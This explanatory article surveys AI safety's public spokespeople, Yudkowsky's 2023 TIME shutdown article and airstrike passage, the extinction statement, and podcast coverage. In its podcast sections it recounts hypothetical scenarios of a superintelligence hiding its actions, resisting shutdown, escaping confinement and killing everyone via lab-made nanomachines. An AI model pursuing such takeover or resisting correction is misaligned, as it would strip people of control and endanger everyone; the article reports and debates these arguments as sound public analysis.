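# Prominent spokespeople and the public image of the AI safety field

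## What AI safety is and who has spoken for it

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. The field grew out of the writings of a few philosophers and programmers around 2000, stayed obscure for most of two decades, and reached a mass audience in 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. Since then, much of what the public has heard about the field has come from a few people, through magazine articles, podcast interviews, best-selling books, lectures and public resignations. Nobody elected them to speak for the field, they disagree with one another, and some hold views that many researchers in the field reject.

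### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system on examples and feedback, then observe what it does, rather than writing its goals down as instructions. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Alignment is only one part of AI safety, which also includes protecting models from theft.

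Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build it. The basic worry is that a superintelligence with goals slightly different from ours would be better than we are at getting its way, and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes this as one of two broad routes to catastrophe that experts fear. The other is people turning a very powerful AI into a weapon.

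Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A world where everybody lives comfortably under machines that nobody can overrule would count as an existential catastrophe, even if no one had died.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people can mean different outcomes by the same number. Suppose two researchers both say their p(doom) is 20%. One means a one-in-five chance that AI kills every human within ten years. The other thinks extinction very unlikely, and means a one-in-five chance that AI systems end up running the world at some point this century, with most people still alive. They disagree about how urgent the problem is, what the warning signs would be and probably what governments should do.

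Isaac King (2024) pointed out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that some people quote the overall chance of disaster while others quote the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives, which adds to the confusion. Someone who sees a 50% chance that it arrives, and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if it does, can truthfully answer either 40% or 20% (half of 40%). A reader replying to King described two people who both expect humanity to lose control but not die out. One calls that a p(doom) of 90%, while the other counts only deaths and says 5%, so they seem to disagree sharply even though they expect the same outcome.

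Even the people who give these numbers don't always put much weight on them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in AI, has put his at 10–20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%. A published p(doom) is much better evidence of how worried the speaker is than of how likely the event is.

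### The groups that outsiders merge

The people who talk about AI's dangers include safety researchers, other AI researchers, campaigners and company executives, though people outside the field tend to treat them as one camp. Safety researchers do the work described above, at companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. AI researchers in general are a far larger group, and most of them work on making systems more capable or more useful. A survey of AI researchers is therefore not a survey of safety researchers, though a headline about "AI experts" could be based on either. Campaigners try to change laws or public opinion, and don't need a research background. Among the executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned of extinction while running companies that build the most powerful systems, so they have a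 financial interest in how people take the warning.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Before co-founding Anthropic, for example, Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda.

Outsiders most easily confuse safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that existing systems do, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and ask who is responsible for it. Many ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction from people whom AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

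Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted papers and authors by the safety and ethics keywords they used, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, the division is less sharp than this finding alone would imply, because by the same keyword test 51% of the authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects.

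The AI safety and AI ethics camps quarrel much more in public debate than in their research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 safety and ethics papers on how they dealt with the tensions between the fields. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. Most of the disengaged papers probably had no reason to discuss those tensions.

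The research is also broader than the public argument about it. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), sorted 383 safety papers, nearly all of them peer-reviewed, into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data is corrupted or unusual. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes whether an AI would let people correct it and what happens when it can modify itself. Those questions are the closest to what the field's best-known spokespeople talk about. The review overstates the contrast somewhat, because its search terms included words like "robust", which catch a good deal of ordinary engineering, and it left out the online forums where much of the work on existential risk appears. Even so, most of the 383 papers would surprise someone who had heard only the best-known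 spokespeople.

### The main voices

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about the danger of AI the longest. He did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog where he published hundreds of articles about the danger, according to a profile in TIME (2023). For years his audience was mostly online. It grew in 2023 through podcasts and a TIME article in which he called for a shutdown of AI development.

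The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He became widely known through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave academic form to arguments that had been circulating in small groups online.

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI, so nearly everyone who had studied the subject already knew of him when he began warning the public about it in books and broadcast lectures.

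Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the issue late, but with more scientific prestige than its other spokespeople. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and his departure made news worldwide. He won a Nobel Prize in physics the following year. Bengio also began speaking out around 2023, and now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence written for governments.

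Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was little known outside the field until 2025, when he and Yudkowsky published the best-seller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Jacob Coxon became famous within days of announcing his resignation on X in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and said he was resigning because the companies were not acting responsibly. By the next day, his post had more than 115 million views. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have received his shares in the company.

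### How a field without elections gets spokespeople

Unlike a medical association, AI safety has no membership list and no body whose members can choose a president or vote on an official position. Nobody can authorise a person to speak for the field or stop them from doing so. In practice, a spokesperson is someone whom outsiders treat as speaking for it. Podcast hosts, editors, event organisers and governments make that choice, and they look for different things.

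One invitation led to others for Yudkowsky, and nobody needed to ask other safety researchers whether he spoke for them. By 2022 he had concluded that nobody was going to make the technology safe in time, and he decided to focus on telling people not to build it. In February 2023 he went on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". The hosts took him seriously, and he told TIME that this was why he made more appearances. TIME published an article by him in March, and a reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing. He also gave a TED talk and appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican member of Congress.

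An editor who cannot judge an argument about alignment can still check a spokesperson's credentials, such as Hinton's Turing Award. Coxon had inside knowledge and had made a visible sacrifice. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers one suspicion about his motives but doesn't show that his forecast is right.

Bengio has the closest thing to an official role in the field, though the role came from governments. The countries at an AI summit at Bletchley, in England, commissioned the report series he leads. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had more than 100 expert contributors. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

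None of these routes favours people whose views are typical of the field, and some may work against them, so the most prominent voices may not be a fair sample. Yudkowsky had time for a media campaign partly because he had given up on the technical work. A researcher who thinks the problem is serious but solvable has a good reason to turn down podcasts and work on solving it. Bengio is an exception, since he is famous and spends his time summarising what a hundred experts can agree on.

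### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement made it much harder than before for journalists to present the fear of extinction as the preoccupation of a few eccentrics.

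The signatories mattered more than the wording, because the Center for AI Safety was presenting the idea of extinction risk from AI through people whose standing did not depend on it. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, as well as Russell, Norvig, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist behind every version of OpenAI's GPT models, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Meta was the notable absence among the large AI companies, as none of its leaders signed. The release named only a selection of notable signatories, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not among them.

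DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported the reason its preamble gave for the brevity: people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion. The brevity was also tactical, because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The sentence therefore contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90% without a reader being able to tell them apart.

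Some critics accused the executives of using the warnings as a distraction. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared them to villains in *Scooby-Doo*, the cartoon in which the monster turns out to be a man in a mask, and said they were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) set her remark beside Mecklin's view that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to start managing the technology. Mecklin edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project. Bender's charge has some force against people who sell AI, but it doesn't fit Hinton well, since he had just left his job at Google, or university professors with no product to promote.

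### Reach and perceived range

A spokesperson's fame can change the field's reach and its perceived range, which are easy to confuse. Reach is how many people, and which decision-makers, have heard the field's concerns and taken them seriously. Perceived range is the spread of views that outsiders believe exists within the field. A podcast could increase reach but narrow perceived range if it persuaded a million listeners that AI might kill everyone and also left them thinking that every safety researcher expects it to.

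Polls that repeat the same question before and after an event could show a change in reach, as could records of officials raising the subject and acting on it. The White House question about Yudkowsky's article is a small piece of such evidence. Audience figures are weaker evidence. Coxon's 115 million views include repeat views and views by people who scrolled past or laughed. Timing can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but the poll came out before the statement, so the statement can't have caused the result. ChatGPT was also spreading during those months and could have frightened people on its own. An experiment avoids this problem by showing an interview to a random half of a group and then comparing the two halves.

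Perceived range has to be measured differently, by asking outsiders what they think safety researchers believe and work on, and comparing their answers with what the researchers report. If outsiders' guesses clustered around one position while researchers' actual views varied widely, the perceived range would be too narrow. Repeating the survey would show whether it was shrinking. Counting who gets quoted in the news is only a partial substitute, because it shows what outsiders could have seen, not what they concluded. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that the emphasis on existential risk could lead the public to think safety research is about nothing else. Their review documents the actual variety of the research, which is half of the comparison, but they did not survey the public.

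The May 2023 statement might have made the AI safety field look broad, because its signatories included textbook authors, company heads and professors on several continents. It could also have made the field look narrow, because they all signed the same sentence, whose most memorable word was "extinction".

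## The 2023 TIME article that called for a shutdown

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in reply to an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute published it at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research continued.

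Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The total eventually reached 31,810. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff said that they had consulted Bengio, Russell and others when writing the letter, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. They also conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with it, and that somebody had maliciously added false names. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation in the same paragraph, so people could sign it for very different reasons.

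Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He explained why in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. But he wrote that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and that its demands were too small. The letter was about "human-competitive" AI, while he thought the real danger began once AI became smarter than people.

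### The argument

The article is an emotional piece of writing, and part of it is about his partner's fear that her daughter will not live to grow up. The argument underneath is roughly this:

1. AI companies are on course to build AI that is much smarter than humans, and one of them could cross a critical line without noticing.
2. Nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people, and nobody understands what goes on inside these systems.
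3. A much smarter AI that did not care about people would use the atoms in their bodies for something else, and would win any fight with them.
4. Humanity would get no second try, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.
5. Learning to do this safely could easily take thirty years, and AI's abilities are advancing far faster than the work on alignment.
6. The people building AI will not stop on their own, since each expects the others to carry on.
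7. Therefore everyone on Earth will probably die unless governments halt the largest training runs everywhere, for as long as it takes.

Yudkowsky's most important claim is that there is no second try. More optimistic researchers can accept that nobody in 2023 knew how to align a superintelligence, but they hope to learn by practising on weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and study. Yudkowsky doubts that this practice will be enough for the first system able to kill everyone, and he said that AI development is less rigorous than the engineering of an ordinary bridge.

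The article is weakest on why there would be a conflict. Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. These comparisons make it plausible that people would lose a fight with a superintelligence, but they don't explain why it would start one. The article offers little explanation beyond its line that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else.

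Yudkowsky also wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues" shared his forecast. That may well be true, but a TIME reader could not tell whether "many" meant most of the field or a small part of it.

### What he wanted governments to do

Yudkowsky's demands went much further than the letter's:

- Stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.
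- Shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower it over the years.
- Track every GPU sold.
- Make international agreements immediately, so that the forbidden work cannot move abroad.
- Be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war.

The limit on computing power has to fall over time because programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less of it. A fixed limit would allow more dangerous systems every year. The chips would be tracked because nobody could enforce a limit without knowing where they were. A country would have little reason to obey if its rivals were free to carry on. If a country carried on regardless, Yudkowsky's answer was an airstrike on the data center.

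Whether all this seems sensible or insane depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. If a forbidden data centre would almost certainly kill everyone, even a dangerous military strike is the safer choice, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who puts the danger at 1% would see the strike as a reckless way to start a war. Yudkowsky gave no percentage in the article, but he called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen".

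### The airstrike passage

Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes depended on governments first agreeing to a moratorium. If intelligence then showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, those governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not call for bombing the data centres that existed in 2023, and he addressed his demands to states rather than private citizens.

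Some headlines kept at least a trace of the condition. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* included both "rogue" and "may". Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* used his own words, and its story opened with the limit on computing power and the tracking of GPUs. Other writers dropped or delayed the condition. Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, described a suggestion that "we start bombing data centers". In Italy, Riccio wrote on the politician Beppe Grillo's blog that an expert considered bombing data centres the only way to stop AI. Futurism began with a call to "militantly put an end to it" and quoted the condition much further down.

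Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is fairer than it looks. Yudkowsky had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he believed that building advanced AI under present conditions would cause extinction. The headline more or less follows from those two claims, but it doesn't mention that he proposed accepting some risk of nuclear war rather than choosing to have one.

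It is easy to see why the passage got so much attention. An airstrike is easier to picture and to fit in a headline than a falling limit on training compute. It was also the newest idea in the article, since the pause letter had already asked governments to track large pools of computing power. And a writer who found the whole argument absurd could quote that one line without addressing the premises. Business Insider, however, led with the call to "shut it all down". These headlines are only examples, not a measure of the coverage as a whole.

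The way reporters described Yudkowsky probably also affected how wide a range of views readers thought the field held. He has no formal training in the subject, but Futurism called him a machine learning researcher, and Data Center Dynamics called him a "leading artificial intelligence safety researcher". Someone who first heard of AI safety that week could easily have concluded that people in the field generally favoured airstrikes.

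Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter over the next two days, and a repost of the TIME article includes his replies. On 30 March he argued that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that he had only been honest about what the treaty he wanted would involve. He wrote that calling this "violence" blurred the difference between lawful and unlawful force. As an example, he said that he thinks some housing rules are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

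The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after losing a data centre to a conventional attack, and that the allies should accept this risk and say so well in advance, because unclear threats had helped to start both world wars. He said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

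Yudkowsky is right about what the article says. But "some risk of nuclear exchange" is easy to misread, and even some sympathetic readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes. The phrase needed an explanation next to it, because most of the magazine's readers will never have seen his tweets explaining it.

The clarifications also didn't answer a better objection, that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky conceded that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. A reader replying to a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* thought Israel had been right, but pointed out that countries had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor. They had limited the spread of nuclear weapons by much milder means.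 Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Osirak is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China, which Vice thought would start a war, "full stop".

### From the magazine to the White House

The day after publication, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject at a White House briefing, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023). He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, to laughter, whether she agreed that this did not sound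 good.

Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that a "comprehensive process" was under way, and that officials had seen "the letter" and understood its concerns. Yudkowsky had refused to sign that letter, so she was answering a question about his article as if he agreed with the signatories. Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes. She thanked Doocy for the drama, and the next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" before asking about an American journalist detained in Russia.

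Much of the coverage treated the exchange as entertainment. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presented it as a joke about a "robot apocalypse", and the Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) put the laughter in the headline. Fox News, Doocy's employer, treated the subject more seriously. According to its report *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the network followed up by asking whether the administration was worried, and the press secretary referred the question to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than a day later.

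In September 2023 TIME put Yudkowsky on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) wrote that Yudkowsky's article had "prompted discussion in the White House press briefing room" about the administration's plans. That is accurate, but the discussion amounted to a few minutes of laughter. Jacobs was TIME's editor in chief, so the magazine was vouching for the influence of an article it had published. The list is good evidence of Yudkowsky's fame but only weak evidence that he had changed anyone's mind.

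The article plainly helped its argument reach more people, but it is much less clear that the officials who heard about it took it seriously.

### Reactions inside the field

People in and around AI safety argued about the article online from the day it came out. Those who welcomed it mostly praised its frankness. Yudkowsky had said what he believed and what acting on it would involve, and some thought this more honest than the open letter's call for a six-month pause, which few people expected to be enough. A few also thought it would be more persuasive. Cynics had suspected some of the letter's supporters of trying to slow down a race they were losing, but they could not suspect Yudkowsky of this because he wanted to end the race altogether. Others hoped that he would make moderate proposals look reasonable by comparison, which social scientists call a radical flank effect.

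Yudkowsky's critics in the field feared that he would discredit it. Many did not share his near-certainty of disaster, and worried that officials and engineers who had begun to take alignment seriously would now associate it with bombing data centers. Some wanted to stay on good terms with the AI companies, where much of the research happens. Critics also worried that if several years passed without a catastrophe, the public would ignore the next warning. The sharpest critics thought that threatening nuclear powers over AI seriously risked getting everyone killed.

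Almost everyone was guessing how outsiders would react to the article, but one reader sent it to four friends who had no connection with the field. A sample that small proves very little. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing down drastically. Another supported safeguards but found the article overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps.

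### Did the article change policy?

Several later policies and proposals resemble parts of what Yudkowsky asked for. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above its own threshold. Both treat computing power as a sign of danger, as Yudkowsky did, though neither limits how much a company may use. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures, is closer to the TIME article than to a six-month pause. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

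Still, the resemblance doesn't show that the article influenced any of them. The pause letter had already called for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power. It also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. Two days after the TIME article, the Institute explained that a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold of computing power, because most researchers considered this a good proxy for how capable a system would be. A civil servant looking for something measurable to regulate could have got the idea from any of these sources or thought of it independently.

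The Institute also had its own reasons for taking a harder line. A year after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that the leading developers had shown that they were mainly committed to speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. Seeing the companies ignore its request would have been enough to convince it of this.

X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reported that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third commercial data centre was hit in Bahrain. These strikes are the closest literal match to what the TIME article proposed, but the resemblance is a coincidence, because they happened during a war and had nothing to do with enforcing a limit on AI training.

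Better evidence of influence would be an official citing the article as a reason for acting, or a draft law that changed after its sponsor read it. The public record from that week suggests the article didn't influence officials. Jean-Pierre described principles and a process that already existed, and the senators Fox News interviewed about overseeing AI spoke of ethics, privacy and a series of hearings. Polls taken in April 2023 can't isolate the article's effect, because the pause letter and Yudkowsky's podcast interviews reached people in the same weeks.

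Russell thought that governments had become more receptive, and he attributed the change to recent advances in AI and to expressions of concern by leading scientists, such as the pause letter. He gave this explanation in a TIME profile quoted in *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), a page from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley. Russell had been consulted on the letter and had signed it, so he is not a neutral judge, but his explanation fits the timing at least as well as one that starts with the TIME article calling for a shutdown.

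## Long podcast interviews, film and online video

Yudkowsky's TIME article takes a few minutes to read. Around the same time, he gave two podcast interviews totaling about seven hours, which left room for much of the reasoning he left out of the article.

### How a long interview makes a spokesperson

A podcast host can invite anyone who seems interesting, but once the recording starts, the guest has most of the control and can set the scenarios, analogies and terms of the argument for hours. A newspaper reporter would normally call a second expert for a reply, while a podcast host usually has to think of objections on the spot and put them to someone who may have been answering them for twenty years.

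*The Idiot* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of Lex Fridman, describes one of the biggest shows of this kind. Fridman is a research scientist at MIT with close to five million YouTube subscribers. He lets his guests talk largely uninterrupted and hardly ever challenges a false statement. An interview with Elon Musk in 2019 took his audience from the thousands into the millions, and other technology leaders followed, including Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Each famous guest brought more listeners, which helped attract other famous guests. Hosts of similar shows often promote one another, and YouTube recommends clips to people who have never heard of the show, which is how the profile's writer found it.

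Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar, told the magazine that Fridman's interviews are "glorified PR". This complaint is fair when the guest is a president who wants to avoid hard questions, but less fair when the guest needs the time to explain a long and unfamiliar argument. Even then, if the host doesn't push back, listeners can't tell which steps other researchers dispute.

### Yudkowsky's interviews in early 2023

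Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky on 20 February 2023. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had meant to end by discussing what AI would do to cryptocurrency, but by then the question seemed pointless to them.

Yudkowsky said he was worried about a later superintelligence and that ChatGPT itself was no threat. In his example, the superintelligence would hide what it was doing, email a laboratory instructions for making proteins, and use the proteins to build microscopic machines that killed everyone at the same moment.

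Yudkowsky also explained why an AI might want something its makers did not, which the TIME article barely does. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Their desires led to children in the environment where they evolved, but had different results once the environment changed. Yudkowsky expects training to shape an AI in a similarly indirect way. The AI would behave well in situations like those it was trained on, but once it became powerful enough to change its situation, it would pursue something else, with no particular reason to keep humans around.

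Adams asked whether this was the consensus view, and Yudkowsky said no. He named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as the main person with a coherent technical case against him, and suggested the economist Robin Hanson as another critic. Listeners therefore learned that the field was divided, but they heard about the other side from Yudkowsky, who described the researchers who disagreed with him as blindly optimistic.

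The hosts were badly shaken, Adams more than Hoffman. Adams recorded an introduction warning people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He wanted to refute Yudkowsky but admitted he didn't know enough to try, and compared himself to a patient whose doctor has told him he is dying. The hosts normally kept their conversation after each show for paying subscribers, but they released this one to everybody as Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023) because "the fate of humanity might depend on it".

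They also turned 19 seconds of the interview into a digital collectible, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*, with a tenth of the proceeds going to MIRI. In it, Yudkowsky says that the first powerful AI will be evil and will kill everybody. The clip leaves out his example about evolution and his admission that most of the field disagrees, and most clips omit the reasoning in the same way.

Lex Fridman's interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky came out on 30 March, the day after the TIME article. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* introduces him as a "researcher, writer, and philosopher", without placing him among other researchers. A page from Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) gives the video 1.8 million YouTube views, compared with 294,537 on a saved copy of the page for the Bankless (2023) interview. The two counts may come from different dates. They also exclude people who listened in a podcast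 app and include people who watched only a few minutes of a three-hour conversation.

This interview went less smoothly. Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking human shut in a box, in a world run by much slower aliens, to show him how a smarter mind might get out and take control. Fridman kept changing the subject. According to TwinMind's summary of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky's advice to young people included "Don't expect it to be a long life".

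Dwarkesh Patel, whose show was then called The Lunar Society, challenged Yudkowsky much more. He suggested that AI systems trained on human writing might start with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor can play a character without becoming that character, and that predicting what millions of different people will write is not the same as being one of them. He accepted that training on human text multiplied the chance of a good outcome, but said that chance was close to zero to begin with.

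Patel thought this was far too confident. If nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, he said, that is a reason to be wary, but it doesn't show that there is no hope. This is probably the most important disagreement in any of the three interviews. Yudkowsky replied that most of the goals an alien mind could have are best served by a world without people, so not knowing the goal is no comfort. That argument works if training picks goals more or less at random from a huge range, but it is much weaker if training on human data makes human-like goals common, which was Patel's point.

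In the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, host Dwarkesh Patel jokes that he spent four hours looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky "explained why I was wrong". He also points listeners to the part where he explains why he still thinks doom is unlikely.

### What listeners made of it

People who already followed the subject were pleased by the exposure. One, in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, welcomed "a real media blitz tour". In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a LessWrong discussion of the Fridman episode, a reader expected it to bring in more newcomers than Bankless or the TIME article. Others there thought Yudkowsky assumed too much knowledge and had not properly explained why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would still gather resources and resist being switched off, the step that makes the danger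 concrete for many people.

Some of the newcomers did turn up, and they questioned what they had heard. One of Fridman's regular listeners thought the story about the box assumed what it was meant to prove. The listener suggested that an AI trained entirely on human writing might be less like a human among aliens than like a very clever human among humans, and such a person would not want to kill everyone. Another newcomer asked why a machine that could live forever would be impatient with slow people.

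Bankless listeners also sent in questions. One asked how software could act in the physical world without people to help it, and Yudkowsky said that it would use people at first and then invent machines to replace them. Another asked why an AI wouldn't just fly off into space and leave Earth alone. He replied that it could, but that using up the Earth's energy on the way out would give it a slightly faster start, and that making an AI care about us even slightly is as hard as making it care completely.

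People who write comments and send in questions are more engaged than most listeners, so their responses are weak evidence about the audience as a whole. Experiments on viewers better show how such interviews affect opinion. But the comments suggest that a long interview can make people take a claim seriously enough to argue with it.

### The other guests

All three hosts gave time to other views in some way. Bankless followed Yudkowsky's suggestion and interviewed Hanson, under the title *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. The title shows how much Yudkowsky's interview had shaped the discussion. Hanson is an economist rather than a safety researcher, so listeners mainly learned that a clever outsider rejected the argument. To learn how safety researchers disagree with each other, they needed to hear from someone like Christiano, who takes the risk seriously but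 is much more hopeful.

Fridman had been covering the subject for years. His first guest was Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, a transcript of Tegmark's second appearance, introduces him as outspoken about existential risk. *Lexicap*, a collection of the show's transcripts, also lists an early episode with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of warnings about existential risk. Listening to every episode would give someone a reasonable idea of the debate, but watching only the Yudkowsky episode after YouTube recommended it would not.

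In 2026 a developer built a search tool for 392 podcast episodes, from shows including Patel's and several devoted to AI safety, which made it possible to compare far more guests. A search for p(doom) found figures from 10% to 99%. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave 90–99%, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about 70%, the writer Scott Alexander around 20%, the philosopher William MacAskill 10–20%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about 10%.

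This is good evidence that the people on these shows do not all expect disaster. But it doesn't show what a typical safety researcher thinks, or even how low the estimates go, because the hosts mostly invite people who already take the problem seriously, and people who think the risk is tiny are less likely to talk in terms of p(doom). When readers pointed this out, the developer agreed and asked for episodes with guests who are below 5% or who reject the whole question. The guests also mean different things by "doom", as people usually do, so some of the spread may come from definitions. Hardly any listener hears all 392 episodes, so the public may never hear the variety in the collection.

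### The AI Doc

A documentary can show a viewer many of these people within two hours. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 (Silverstein, 2026, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*). It opened in cinemas on 27 March. In the film, Roher is about to become a father, and he asks the experts whether this is a terrible time to have a child.

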